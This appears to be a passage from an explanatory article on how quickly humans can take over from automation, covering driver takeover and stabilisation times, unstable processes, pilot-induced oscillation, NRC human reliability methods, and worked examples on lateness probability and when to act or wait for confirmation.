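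Published driving data allow a similar estimate. Ten of the studies in Zhang and colleagues' analysis gave only a median takeover time, so they multiplied it by 1.123 to estimate the mean. They had calculated this ratio from 14 studies that reported both. If individual drivers' times are lognormal and σ is the standard deviation of their logarithms, then

mean ÷ median = exp(σ² ÷ 2)

95th percentile ÷ median = exp(1.645σ).

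In a lognormal distribution, a mean-to-median ratio of 1.123 gives σ = 0.48, so the 95th percentile is about 2.2 times the median. With a mean of 2.72 seconds, half of drivers would respond within 2.4 seconds and 95 per cent within 5.4. About 1.4 per cent would take longer than 7 seconds, the time budget researchers have most often used for distracted drivers.

This comparison is only a rough guide, because the mean of 2.72 seconds combines very different experiments. But it shows that a time budget of more than twice the mean can still be too short for some drivers. Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that the drivers who crash are outliers in the distribution of takeover times.

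### Whether watching makes people slower

As the first section described, Bainbridge argued that people who only watch a process lack an up-to-date picture of it and lose their skill at controlling it. Both problems could slow the diagnosis and the decision, and lost skill could also make the first action ineffective.

The evidence that Bainbridge cited on the first point is mixed. Ephrath and Young found in 1981 that manual control gave better results than automation when people had one thing to control, but that the autopilot gave better results in a cockpit simulator, where people had much more to do. They also observed that people need time to switch from monitoring to controlling. In another study, pilots using an autopilot reported planning less thoroughly in abnormal environmental conditions but more thoroughly when something was wrong with the aircraft. The autopilot may have freed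 them to think about the emergency.

Automation doesn't always worsen the supervisor's understanding of the process. A pilot who uses the time freed from routine flying to plan may be better prepared than one flying by hand, but a pilot who hands over the flying and stops following the situation will have more to catch up on.

The longer takeover times in heavy traffic fit Bainbridge's argument, since a driver who looks up from a phone has more cars to locate. But heavy traffic also makes a lane change harder for a driver who has been steering all along. Without a comparison group of manual drivers facing the same hazard, the experiment can't show how much of the delay comes from having looked away.

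Bainbridge's argument about skill decay relied partly on studies of operators who had to move a process to a new level. Experienced operators did this smoothly with few actions, while inexperienced ones overshot in both directions. This shows that practice builds skill, but not how quickly an experienced operator loses that skill after practice stops or how much time the loss would add to an engagement.

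The driving experiments can't settle the question of skill decay either, because the periods of automated driving were too short for drivers to lose their skills. In Liang and colleagues' simulator, the car drove itself for only 30 to 60 seconds before each request. Eriksson and Stanton's requests came at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds. Drivers were faster on their second takeover than on their first, which shows that recent practice helps, but part of the gain may come from knowing what the experiment involves. Measuring skill decay would require following the same people through months of automated driving or plant operation.

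Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. For failures that leave little time, she proposed training operators in a few responses until they can carry them out without much thought. Such a response can make the process safer, which gives the operator time to diagnose the fault. However, designers must understand the possible failures well enough to know that a practised response exists for each kind.

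### Predicting a driver's takeover time

If a car could predict its driver's takeover time, it could issue the takeover request earlier when the driver was likely to be slow. Liang and colleagues propose setting each time budget by adding a fixed buffer to the predicted takeover time.

The prediction is difficult because many factors affect the result. Liang and colleagues identified 23 in their review, many of which influence one another. An earlier model by Gold, Happee and Bengler used data from six simulator experiments. The time budget, traffic density and the driver's previous experience of takeovers were significant predictors, while age and the driver's other task had only minor effects. But as Zhang and colleagues point out, all six experiments used two crashed vehicles blocking the lane, so the model may not work for a different hazard.

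Cars already collect some of the necessary information. Liang and colleagues rate road sensors, the car's system logs, and steering and pedal sensors as widely validated sources for prediction. In their text, they describe cameras that track where the driver is looking as ready for use, but in their table they rate the validation of this signal as still "emerging". Heart-rate monitors and similar devices might reveal how busy or tired a driver is, but their readings are noisy.

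DeepTake, a neural network from 2021, combines data from the car with physiological signals from the driver to classify takeovers by how long they are likely to take. Overall accuracy is a poor way to judge such a system. If 5 per cent of drivers are slow, a system that labels everyone fast is right 95 per cent of the time but misclassifies every driver who needs more warning. The opposite error, labelling a fast driver slow, only makes the request earlier than necessary, so a useful test would report the two errors separately.

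Liang and colleagues also tried a simple rule based on their simulator experiment. It adds 6.35 seconds to a predicted takeover time of 3 seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds to a longer one. They chose these buffers from drivers' answers about how much time they would have liked. The resulting time budgets differed from the drivers' preferences by 13 per cent less on average than a fixed budget of 7 seconds did.

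The comparison may make the rule look better than it is. Drivers generally wanted more than 7 seconds, so a longer fixed budget might have done as well, and the participants never experienced the adjusted budgets. The rule also has an odd jump, giving 9.35 seconds to a driver with a predicted takeover time of 3 seconds but only 8.4 seconds to one with a predicted time of 3.1 seconds.

Even an accurate prediction helps only if the car detects the hazard early enough to use it. Liang and colleagues intend their method for non-urgent situations, such as an obstruction that the car detects well in advance. When another vehicle suddenly cuts in, the car has to request a takeover or brake immediately, however slow the driver's predicted response.

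## Stabilisation time: from the first action to a steady process

Processes take time to respond to a correct action, and the person then has to judge how hard to correct and when to stop. A driver who turns the wheel after two seconds still has to bring the car back to a steady path. In a plant, the pressure may keep rising for another minute or more after an operator opens the right valve.

### Dead time and lag

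Control engineers divide a slow response into two parts. During the *dead time* nothing happens, for example because cold water is still travelling along a pipe. The *lag* follows, as the effect gradually builds up. Engineers describe lag by a time constant, as they do for sensors. The response reaches 95 per cent of its full strength after three time constants and 98 per cent after about four.

The operator of the pressure vessel needs 6 minutes to open a valve and has 7 minutes 18 seconds before the vessel bursts at 10 bar. That is enough time if the valve works at once. When the operator opens it, 10.7 minutes after the fault, the pressure is 9.35 bar and rising by 0.5 bar a minute. If the valve has a dead time of 30 seconds and a time constant of 2 minutes, whether the vessel bursts depends on how strong the valve's effect eventually becomes.

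| Pressure the valve removes at full effect | Arrest time | Highest pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bar a minute | 1.1 minutes | 9.7 bar |
| 1 bar a minute | 1.9 minutes | 9.9 bar |
| 0.6 bar a minute | 4.1 minutes, if the vessel held | 10.2 bar, so the vessel bursts |

If the fault raises the pressure at a rate *r* and the valve removes it at a rate *c* at full effect, then

arrest time = dead time + time constant × ln(*c* ÷ (*c* − *r*)).

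The arrest time grows quickly when the correction is only slightly stronger than the fault. All three valves can eventually reverse the rise, but the weakest does so too late.

In the middle case, subtracting the arrest time from the time to harm gives 10.1 minutes as the latest time for effective action, so the operator appears to be too late. The vessel still survives because the rise slows before it stops.

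The pressure then takes almost 10 more minutes to fall back below the alarm threshold of 6 bar. The stabilisation time is therefore at least 11.7 minutes, about six times the arrest time. The operator also has to ease the valve back before the pressure reaches its target, because that adjustment has the same dead time and lag. If the operator sets the valve to balance the fault exactly while the pressure is falling by 0.5 bar a minute, the pressure falls another 1.25 bar before it levels off.

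### When recovery becomes impossible

The fault in the pressure vessel pushes equally hard throughout. In an unstable process, the deviation drives its own growth, as in the self-heating reactor from the second section. A simple equation for such a process is

d*x*/d*t* = *x* ÷ *T* + *u*.

Here *x* is the deviation, *T* is the time in which it grows 2.7-fold if nobody acts, and *u* is the correction. The correction can't exceed some size *U*, because a valve can't open beyond fully open. At full strength it subtracts *U* from the rate of growth, so the deviation shrinks only if *x* ÷ *T* is less than *U*. Recovery is therefore possible only while

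*x* < *T* × *U*.

Suppose *T* is 10 seconds, *U* is 0.5 units per second, the deviation starts at 0.5 units and harm occurs at 8 units. The limit of recovery is 10 × 0.5 = 5 units. Without correction, the deviation passes 5 units after 23.0 seconds and 8 units after 27.7 seconds. The table shows the effect of applying the full correction at different moments.

| Correction starts after | Deviation at that moment | Result |
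|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1.4 units | Back to zero in 3 seconds |
| 20 seconds | 3.7 units | Back to zero in 13 seconds |
| 22 seconds | 4.5 units | Back to zero in 23 seconds |
| 23 seconds | 4.99 units | Back to zero in 60 seconds |
| 24 seconds | 5.5 units | Keeps growing and causes harm at 42 seconds |

The correction in this example has no dead time or lag, so whenever recovery is possible, the deviation starts to shrink immediately and the arrest time is zero. Subtracting the arrest time from the time to harm would therefore put the latest effective action at 27.7 seconds, which is 4.7 seconds too late. During those 4.7 seconds, the process is still inside its safe limit, but no available correction can keep it there.

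An operator who acts at 24 seconds may also think the action is working, because it slows the growth and delays the harm by 14 seconds. The extra time is useful only if somebody finds a stronger correction.

Dead time and lag make the deadline earlier. A dead time of 2 seconds moves it from 23.0 to 21.0 seconds. A lag with a time constant τ reduces the limit of recovery to *T* × *U* × *T* ÷ (*T* + τ), because the deviation keeps growing while the correction builds up. With a time constant of 2 seconds, the limit falls from 5 units to 4.2, and dead time and lag together move the deadline to 19.2 seconds. A stronger correction makes the deadline later, but only until the limit of recovery reaches 8 units, where the harm occurs. If the correction works at once, the limit reaches 8 units when *U* is 0.8, and raising *U* further would not move the deadline.

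A controller's "region of attraction" is the set of states from which it can bring a process back. Glattfelder and Schaufelberger (2005), in *Antiwindup and Override Control for Exponentially Unstable Systems with Actuator Constraints*, describe this region as "very limited" for exponentially unstable processes. Their actuator, the device that carries out a correction, such as a valve or a motor, was limited in both position and speed. They propose a controller that can recover from larger deviations by using more of the actuator's range. Even an ideal controller could not bring the process back from beyond the boundary set by the actuator's strength.

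*Respect the unstable* (Stein, 2003) discusses the same combination of instability and limited inputs, and notes that inadequate control systems have led to deaths in such cases.

### How a late correction makes the process oscillate

A pilot sees that the aircraft's nose is too low and pulls back on the stick. If the aircraft responds late, the pilot may pull harder, and when the nose comes level the aircraft still hasn't responded to the extra pull. The nose then rises too far, the pilot pushes forward, and the same thing happens in the other direction. This cycle is called a pilot-induced oscillation. Some engineers prefer the term "aircraft-pilot coupling", because the pilot and the aircraft produce the oscillation together.

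Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2020), in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*, describe a standard model of a pilot and aircraft, the crossover model, which shows when this happens. In its simplest form, the pilot's corrections reduce the deviation at a rate proportional to its size a moment earlier:

d*x*/d*t* = −*k* × *x*(*t* − τ).

Here *k* is the strength of the correction and τ is the total delay of the pilot and the aircraft. The result depends on the product *k*τ:

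- Below 0.37 (1 ÷ e), the deviation returns to zero without overshooting.
- Between 0.37 and 1.57 (π ÷ 2), it overshoots, but the swings die away.
- Above 1.57, each swing is larger than the last.

Suppose the total delay is 0.3 seconds and the pilot corrects with a strength *k* of 3 per second. The product is 0.9, so the aircraft overshoots but settles. If damage to the aircraft adds 0.4 seconds of delay, the product rises to 2.1 and the swings grow, even though the pilot is correcting no more strongly than before. The pilot would have to reduce *k* below 2.2 per second to stop the growth, and to about 0.5 to avoid overshooting, but an alarmed pilot may increase it instead.

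If the aircraft is stable by itself, the pilot can end the oscillation by letting go of the stick. In an unstable process, letting go allows the deviation to grow, so a correction can be too weak as well as too strong. In the example with *T* = 10 seconds, a correction proportional to the deviation must have a strength above 0.1 per second to overcome the growth. With a delay of 2 seconds, any strength between 0.10 and 0.72 per second works. With a delay of 8 seconds, the range shrinks to between 0.10 and 0.14. At 10 seconds or more, no strength works, even if *U* is unlimited. An operator who responds to the trend as well as the size of the deviation can tolerate a longer delay.

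Saab's Gripen fighter is unstable by design and needs a computer to keep it flying. In 1989, on one of its first test flights, a prototype went into a pilot-induced oscillation while landing and crashed. The pilot survived, but the accident delayed the programme substantially.

Operators who overshoot because they are out of practice, as Bainbridge described, can cause the same kind of oscillation over minutes. In the pressure vessel, the reading keeps rising for almost two minutes after the operator opens a strong enough valve. An operator who thinks the valve has failed because the reading is still rising, and opens a second one, may later have to deal with pressure that is falling too fast.

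### Handing over before the controls reach their limit

An autopilot often works until it can no longer control the aircraft, then disconnects and leaves the pilot with controls that are already close to their limits. Eraslan and colleagues tested two ways to involve the pilot earlier. Both use what they call "capacity for maneuver", a measure of how far the control inputs are from the actuators' limits. In the unstable example, it would correspond to the part of *U* that the controller isn't yet using.

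In the first design, the pilot takes over when this reserve starts to change unusually fast compared with normal flight. Participants used a joystick and tried to keep a blue sphere on a screen, representing the aircraft's nose, inside a moving circle. A simple autopilot with fixed settings flew first. After an anomaly, a sound signalled that the participant should take over.

The anomalies made the simulated aircraft respond more slowly and more weakly. The "harsh" one added a dead time of 0.2 seconds and a lag with a time constant of 0.2 seconds, while the "mild" one added 0.18 and 0.11 seconds. According to the paper's equations, a constant stick input eventually moved the nose a fifth as fast as before in the harsh case and a ninth as fast in the mild one, so the mild anomaly weakened the response more.

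Fifteen people flew with the harsh anomaly and three with the mild one, and each group included a pilot. Each person experienced three alert times: immediate, late, and one based on the change in the reserve. The errors in the table are in the experiment's own units.

| Anomaly | Alert | Human in control after | Tracking error after the anomaly | Rise in error over the 10 seconds after the anomaly |
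|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | None, autopilot only | – | 478 | – |
| | Immediate | 1.0 s | 354 | 82 |
| | Based on reserve, 1.1 s | 2.1 s | 348 | 26 |
| | Late, 5.5 s | 6.6 s | 383 | 216 |
| Mild | None, autopilot only | – | 408 | – |
| | Immediate | 1.0 s | 236 | 209 |
| | Based on reserve, 6.2 s | 7.2 s | 217 | 203 |
| | Late, 10 s | 11.1 s | 259 | 196 |

Every human takeover gave a smaller tracking error than leaving this autopilot in control. The reserve-based alert gave the smallest error for both anomalies, but it wasn't significantly better than an immediate alert. Eraslan and colleagues conclude that the pilot shouldn't take over too late but may not need to act immediately.

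The last column gives the best evidence for waiting, because the reserve-based alert produced a much smaller rise in error than the immediate one when the anomaly was harsh. But the column covers the 10 seconds after the anomaly, whether the autopilot or the participant was flying. With the late alert in the mild case, participants took over after 11.1 seconds, so the figure of 196 describes only the autopilot. It is also the lowest of the three mild results, so this measure can't be used to compare how smooth the handovers were in the mild case.

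The researchers calculated the alert times in advance, so the experiment tested when to hand over but not whether pilots can judge the reserve for themselves. A large reserve also doesn't prove good control. The autopilot flying alone kept more in reserve than any of the humans because it failed to use the controls effectively against the anomaly.

In the second design, the autopilot always keeps control and the pilot supervises it. The pilot adjusts a setting that keeps the control inputs away from their limits but makes the aircraft follow the commanded path less closely. Ten participants from the first experiment tried this design with a detailed model of an F-16 fighter. Two anomalies cut the effectiveness of the aircraft's controls to 20 per cent and then 15 per cent of normal.

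The supervised autopilot followed its path better and kept more in reserve than three autopilots that worked alone, two of which failed to respond to the second anomaly. This division of work suits a person who responds late, because the autopilot makes the rapid corrections and the person only chooses a setting.

But the participants had a good deal of help. In training they learned the best setting for each severity of a single anomaly, and during the test a colour and a sound indicated how severe each anomaly was. In the version that performed best, the autopilot also received an estimate of the severity. Eraslan and colleagues intended the pilot to provide this estimate, but in the experiment the computer supplied it with a fixed error. They didn't compare the two designs, so the results can't show whether a pilot should take over or supervise.

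### How long drivers take to steer steadily

*Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) measured how drivers steered during the first minute after automation switched off. It reported results for 37 people who drove a simulated motorway with the automation set to 70 miles an hour. In one drive, the automation switched off every 6 minutes. In another, it switched off when the driver had looked away from the road for 10 seconds or more. After each minute of manual driving, it could switch on again.

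Merat and colleagues divided the minute into 5-second steps and measured how much the car wandered in its lane and how many small, quick corrections the driver made. Both figures were low for about 10 seconds, rose sharply, and settled after 35 to 40 seconds. When the automation had switched off because the driver was looking away, the driver's gaze also remained erratic for up to 40 seconds.

The first 10 seconds look the steadiest, probably because the automation had left the car in the centre of its lane and the drivers had hardly begun to steer. A test based only on low variation would have classed them as stable at the start, before they had shown good control.

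Later experiments give shorter times. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus, 2024) analysed 704 takeovers in a simulated city. The drivers had been playing a puzzle game on a phone, and the car gave them at least 5 seconds' warning. Their steering settled about 8 seconds after they took over, and their speed after 8 to 10 seconds.

In *Automation Aftereffects* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2022), 17 people drove a real car on a test track and steered through a simulated road-work zone marked by cones at about 60 to 70 km/h. Each person did this once after manual driving, once after 4.5 minutes of automated driving and once after 14 minutes of it. After automation, they started to steer at about the same time as in the manual drive or earlier. They drove slightly faster and accelerated a little harder, but nobody crashed. Pipkorn and colleagues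 also cite a test on public roads in which drivers steadied their driving within 5 seconds.

These effects were smaller than in earlier simulator experiments, but the real car may not be the only reason. The request to take over came 5 to 7 seconds before the cones were visible, so drivers could settle before they had to manoeuvre. The manual drive also always came first, so participants had already practised with the cones when they drove after automation.

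Evidence from ordinary roads covers the driver's hands and eyes better than the steering. Researchers recorded 14 drivers in the Boston area who each drove a Cadillac with a hands-free system for a month, and analysed 187 occasions when the system disengaged. Most drivers had at least one hand on the wheel within 1.5 seconds. They then looked at the road less than before because they kept checking the instrument display. Their attention to the road began to recover only after 6.1 seconds. The analysis stopped 10 seconds after each disengagement, and the car kept itself centred in the lane until the driver steered, so these figures can't show when the steering became steady.

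### What counts as stable

The table compares different signs of stability. It includes two results from other researchers that Gruden and colleagues cite in their review.

| Sign of stability | When it appeared | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time looking away from the road stops changing | 2 seconds | Gruden and colleagues |
| Pupil size, a sign of mental effort, stops changing | 6 seconds | Gruden and colleagues |
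| Steering-wheel movement stops changing | 8 seconds | Gruden and colleagues |
| Driver says "stable" | 11.5, 22.7 and 28.7 seconds on average in three experiments | Cited in the review |
| Lane position and small steering corrections settle | 35–40 seconds | Merat and colleagues |
| Skin conductance, a sign of stress, settles | Not within the period observed | Gruden and colleagues |
| Driver stays in the lane | More than 5 minutes for about a quarter of drivers | Cited in the review |

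Some of the difference comes from when each study started timing. Merat and colleagues started when the automation switched off, so their 35 to 40 seconds include the engagement time, whereas Gruden and colleagues started when the driver took over.

The length of the observation matters more. Gruden and colleagues treated a measure as stable once it no longer differed significantly from any later interval, and their last interval began 12 seconds after the takeover, so they could not have detected a change that came after 20 seconds. In the motorway experiment, the burst of steering corrections had only just begun at 12 seconds. The city drivers may really have settled sooner, since they were driving more slowly and had chosen when to take over, but the 12-second limit makes it impossible to tell.

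Researchers also interpret the same behaviour in different ways. Merat and colleagues found more small corrections after the predictable switch-offs and took them as a sign of better control. *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior* reports an average of 8.9 steering reversals in one scenario and 13.8 to 14.6 in the other three. Drivers differed more from one another as the situation became more urgent. Many reversals may mean that a driver is attentive, is avoiding an obstacle or has started to oscillate, so the count alone can't show whether the car is under control.

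*Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* measures stability by the highest sideways acceleration during the takeover. This reflects how sharply the driver steered but not how long the car took to settle. A driver who drifts gently from side to side for a minute would score better than one who swerves hard and then straightens up at once.

When a car has to avoid one obstacle, the early measures of steering and lane position matter most. If another hazard may follow, the driver's attention and stress matter too. Gruden and colleagues suggest that drivers still stressed from one takeover might respond worse to the next emergency, but they didn't test this by presenting a second hazard before drivers had recovered from the first.

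## Calculating the latest moment to intervene and the chance of being late

An analyst can calculate the latest moment to act by subtracting the estimated detection delay and arrest time from the estimated time to harm. Predicting how often people will miss that moment is harder, because some people need several times as long as others.

### A tank that overflows after an hour

A valve sticks open and a large storage tank starts to fill at a steady rate. It will overflow after 60 minutes, and the high-level alarm sounds after 20. The operator can stop the flow by closing another valve far upstream, but the liquid already in the pipeline keeps arriving at the same rate for 5 more minutes. Half of all crews need 12 minutes or less to close the valve after the alarm, and 95 per cent need 36 minutes or less. All these figures are invented. If the engagement times are lognormal, the calculation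 is as follows:

1. The latest effective action is at 60 − 5 = 55 minutes after the fault.
2. The time available is 55 − 20 = 35 minutes.
3. The spread of the engagement times, measured by the standard deviation of their logarithms, is σ = ln(36 ÷ 12) ÷ 1.645 = 0.668.
4. The chance of being late is 1 − Φ(ln(35 ÷ 12) ÷ 0.668), or about 5.4 per cent. Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*.
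5. If the valve sticks 0.5 times a year, the yearly rate of late interventions is 0.5 × 0.054 = 0.027, or one in about 37 years.

Even with an average of 37 years between overflows, the chance of at least one in the first ten years is 24 per cent if the faults occur at random.

An operator who wants a 95 per cent chance of success must start by minute 19, which is 36 minutes before the latest effective action. The alarm sounds at minute 20, one minute too late for this, even though the time margin is 192 per cent of the median engagement time. An operator who starts at minute 43 has an even chance.

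If the alarm sounded 10 minutes earlier, the time available would rise from 35 to 45 minutes and the share of late interventions would fall to about 2.4 per cent, or one late intervention in 84 years. All these figures are based on the operator being free when the alarm sounds. If the operator is busy with another anomaly, the wait adds to the engagement time.

### How the NRC separates being late from being wrong

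The tank calculation covers operators who do the right thing too late, but others may do the wrong thing in good time. NRC's IDHEAS-ECA method estimates the two probabilities separately. *P*t is the probability that the time required exceeds the time available, for a crew that works at a normal pace without complications. *P*c is the probability that the crew fails because of a mistake, although it has enough time. The intervention succeeds only if the crew avoids both kinds of failure, so the overall probability of failure is

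*P* = 1 − (1 − *P*c)(1 − *P*t).

If the tank's operators also have a 2 per cent chance of responding wrongly, the overall probability of failure is 1 − 0.98 × 0.946, or 7.3 per cent. At 0.5 faults a year, that is about one failure every 27 years.

To find *P*c, the analyst divides the action into critical tasks and decides which of five functions each task depends on: detection, understanding, decision-making, execution and coordination between teams. Each function has a base probability of failure, which depends on how familiar the scenario is, how good the information is and how complex the task is. Seventeen other factors, such as noise, poor displays and fatigue, can raise it. Each factor has a weight *w*, the ratio of the error rate with that factor to the error rate without it:

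probability of failure = base probability × (1 + sum of (*w* − 1)) ÷ recovery factor.

With a base probability of 0.001 and two factors with weights of 2 and 3, the result is 0.001 × (1 + 1 + 2) = 0.004. The recovery factor accounts for crews that notice and correct their mistakes, so a factor of 2 would halve the result. NRC sets it to 1 by default and offers no reference values. The agency also warns that its error data come from people who already checked their own or one another's work, so an analyst who adds a recovery factor may count the same checking twice.

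Time also affects *P*c, so the separation isn't complete. Time pressure is one of the seventeen factors, and a crew can correct a mistake only if enough time remains. An earlier alarm can therefore reduce both probabilities.

For *P*t, the method uses a distribution for the time available as well as for the time required:

*P*t = ∫ (1 − *F*(*t*)) *g*(*t*) d*t*.

*F*(*t*) is the share of crews that finish within time *t*, and *g*(*t*) describes how likely each value of the time available is. The formula takes every possible time available, finds the share of crews that would need longer, and averages the results according to how likely each time is. If both times are lognormal and independent, with medians *m*r (required) and *m*a (available) and spreads σr and σa, the answer is

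*P*t = 1 − Φ(ln(*m*a ÷ *m*r) ÷ √(σr² + σa²)).

In NRC's worked example, the time required has a median of 20 minutes and a 95th percentile of 24. The time available has a median of 30 minutes and a 95th percentile of 35. NRC calculated *P*t with different assumptions about the time available.

| Assumed distribution of the time available | *P*t |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 30 minutes | 0.00013 |
| Lognormal | 0.0029 |
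| Gamma | 0.0029 |
| Normal | 0.0059 |
| Weibull | 0.025 |

The estimated risk is 22 times smaller with a fixed time than with the lognormal distribution. The NRC warns that a fixed value underestimates *P*t, but Chang recommends using fixed values until better guidance exists.

The choice of curve matters almost as much. The four curves have the same median and 95th percentile but differ at the low end, where crews run out of time. One case in 20 leaves less than about 26 minutes under the lognormal and less than 23 under the Weibull. An analyst who can estimate only two points on the curve would do better to choose the median and a low percentile than the median and a high one.

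Uncertainty in the time available matters much less for the tank. If the time available has a median of 35 minutes and falls between 25 and 49 minutes in 90 per cent of cases, the share of late interventions rises only from 5.4 to 6.2 per cent. The crews' times already vary so much that a little more variation hardly changes the result.

*Human Reliability Analysis of See-and-Flee Actions* (Franklin, Grasso and Levine, 2022) applies the method outside reactor control rooms, to workers who must leave at once when they notice a release of hazardous material, such as uranium hexafluoride. It compares a confined space, a large indoor space and an outdoor area, and calculates *P*t once for the whole escape rather than for each task within it. It sets the time available at 60 seconds in all three settings. A larger release would probably leave less time, so the fixed value may understate the danger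 to workers.

### Whether a 100 per cent margin is enough

Under the draft guidance by Xing and colleagues, analysts may test whether the time available is at least twice as long as the average crew needs, or whether it is long enough for the slowest crews. If the action passes either test, they estimate only the probability of a mistake. Otherwise, they have to assume that the crew will fail or justify a smaller margin with a more careful analysis.

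With 35 minutes available, the tank passes a test based on the mean engagement time, which is 15 minutes and leaves a margin of 133 per cent. It fails a test based on the 95th percentile, because one crew in 20 needs more than 36 minutes. The chance of being late is 5.4 per cent, but an analyst could take the first result to mean that lateness is impossible or the second to mean that failure is certain.

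The table shows how many crews are late when the margin is exactly 100 per cent. All the times are lognormal, and the time available is fixed.

| 95th percentile ÷ median | Late, if the margin is over the median | Late, if the margin is over the mean | Margin over the median that keeps late crews to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.585 | 0.7% | 0.4% | 92% |
| 2 | 5% | 3% | 167% |
| 3 | 15% | 9% | 373% |
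| 6 | 26% | 12% | 1,160% |

The ratio of 1.585 is NRC's suggested default when an analyst has only one estimate of the time required. The 100 per cent rule works well with that spread. However, the ratio comes from actions inside control rooms, and NRC cautions that it may be too optimistic for work elsewhere in the plant. Chang reports ratios as high as six for some control-room actions. A ratio of six would require a margin more than ten times as large to keep late crews to 1 per cent.

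The guidance refers to the average crew time, so the mean column is the fairer test. The measured spreads also exaggerate *P*t, because they include time lost to mistakes that should be counted in *P*c. The rule applies to written procedures whose timing plants have already checked, and Xing and colleagues suggest a larger margin for unusual cases such as failed instruments. Even so, a 9 per cent chance of being late is too large to omit. If the chance of a mistake is 1 per cent, most failures will be late responses, which the estimate leaves out.

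The percentage margin also depends on where the analyst counts the arrest time. Including the tank's 5 minutes in both the time required and the time available lowers the margin over the median from 192 to 135 per cent. The chance of being late is still 5.4 per cent, so it is a safer figure to compare between plants.

### Which interval is cheapest to shorten

Cutting a minute from either the detection delay or the arrest time has the same effect on the tank, because it adds a minute to the time available. Cutting a minute from every crew's engagement time also has this effect. At 35 minutes, each extra minute reduces the share of late interventions by about half a percentage point. The table compares some larger changes.

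| Change | Late interventions | Average interval between them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4% | 37 years |
| Typical crews improve: median 10 minutes, 95th percentile still 36 | 5.4% | 37 years |
| Every crew responds 2 minutes sooner | 4.6% | 44 years |
| A valve nearer the tank cuts the arrest time from 5 minutes to 1 | 3.9% | 52 years |
| Faults become half as frequent | 5.4% | 73 years |
| The alarm sounds 10 minutes earlier | 2.4% | 84 years |
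| Slow crews improve: median still 12 minutes, 95th percentile 24 | 0.6% | about 360 years |

Training that makes the typical crew faster but doesn't help the slowest ones prevents almost no late interventions here, because the typical crew was already in time. Reducing the 95th percentile response time from 36 to 24 minutes prevents about nine in ten late interventions. Managers who judge training by the average response time would therefore prefer the wrong programme. But crews may be slow for different reasons, such as a confusing display or a locked door, and fixing all of these problems may cost far more than moving an alarm.

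To compare costs, an analyst can put a value on each change:

yearly benefit = anomalies per year × reduction in the share of late interventions × cost of the harm.

If an overflow costs $10 million, the earlier alarm is worth 0.5 × 0.031 × $10 million, or about $150,000 a year. Changing an alarm setting costs almost nothing, but a lower threshold produces more false alarms. If each false alarm costs $2,000 in lost work, the change saves money as long as it adds fewer than about 75 a year. Crews may also start to doubt the alarm, and spending 10 more minutes checking it would cancel the whole gain.

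### Acting now or waiting for confirmation

An operator who doubts an alarm can act at once and risk a needless shutdown, or check first and lose time. Suppose that a check always gives the right answer. Waiting for it is worthwhile if

*p* × (*q*later − *q*now) × *H* < (1 − *p*) × *C*.

Here *p* is the probability that the anomaly is real, *H* is the cost of the harm and *C* is the cost of a needless intervention. The two values of *q* are the chances of being late if the operator starts after the check or starts now. The left side is the expected cost of the lost time, and the right side is the expected saving from avoiding a needless intervention.

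Suppose the overflow costs $10 million, a needless shutdown costs $200,000, and inspecting the tank takes 5 minutes. At the alarm, waiting 5 minutes raises the chance of being late from 5.4 to 8.5 per cent, so the operator should check before shutting down if the probability of a real fault is below 40 per cent. With 20 minutes left, the same check raises the chance of being late from 22 to 37 per cent, so the operator should check only if that probability is below 12 per cent. If one alarm in five is real, the operator should check first when the alarm sounds, but 15 minutes later should shut down without checking.

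If an alarm is very reliable, the operator has no reason to check it. In an example from *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), a control-room operator receives an alert that a milk container is empty and can either start cleaning it or go and look. If the container is empty, going to look costs 750 shekels. When the operator also believes it is empty, the alert is right 99.997 per cent of the time. The alert is so reliable that the operator should start cleaning even when they suspect it is false. The operator then contributes nothing to the choice of action, so a machine could do the job equally well.

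Checks that are sometimes wrong are harder to judge. Suppose one tank alarm in five is real, and each 5-minute inspection is correct 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The table gives the expected cost of the best decisions under each plan, excluding the cost of necessary shutdowns.

| Plan | Expected cost per alarm |
|---|---|
| Act at once | $269,000 |
| Make one inspection, then decide | $330,000 |
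| Make up to two inspections, then decide | $228,000 |
| Make one inspection that is always right | $170,000 |

A single imperfect inspection is worse than none because it takes 5 minutes and can't change the decision. Even if it finds nothing wrong, the chance of a real fault is still 2.7 per cent, and an overflow is so expensive that the operator should shut down anyway.

A second inspection can change the decision. If both inspections find nothing wrong, the chance of a real fault falls to 0.3 per cent and the operator can safely leave the plant running. If the first inspection confirms the fault, the operator should act immediately. The first inspection is therefore worth doing only if there is time for a second.

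Mathematicians call this an optimal-stopping problem. They solve it by starting at the last possible decision and working backwards, comparing at each step the loss from acting now with the expected loss from waiting for more evidence. *Quickest Detection for Human-Sensor Systems using Quantum Decision Theory* (2022) uses two standard penalties, one for announcing a change before it has happened and one for each step of delay after it has. *Balancing Suspense and Surprise* (2016) is closer to the operator's position. Its model also penalises each observation and, separately, an adverse event that occurs before the decision-maker reaches a conclusion.

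Delay usually matters only when the anomaly is real. *Fire Now, Fire Later* (2019) makes this point about alarms in business processes, where many standard methods for early prediction penalise a late "all is well" as heavily as a late alarm. For the tank, a slow inspection may cost $10 million if the alarm is real, but it wastes only a few minutes of somebody's time if the alarm is false.

*When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) proves that if a decision-maker gives more weight to accuracy and less to delay, the best moment to raise an alert either stays the same or moves later. The proof assumes that the decision-maker always makes the best use of the evidence, which real operators may not do. Likewise, in the tank example, if a needless shutdown costs $1 million instead of $200,000, the operator should wait for a perfect inspection whenever the probability of a real fault is below 77 per cent,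 up from 40 per cent.

### When operators change the time they have

These models assume that the process continues unchanged while the operator waits, but an operator can often do something useful in the meantime. If the tank's operator partly closes the upstream valve 6 minutes after the alarm and halves the flow, the smaller flow reaches the tank at minute 31, and the tank overflows at minute 89 instead of 60. Even if the operator then needs the full engagement time to diagnose the fault and stop the flow, the chance of being late is only 0.9 per cent.

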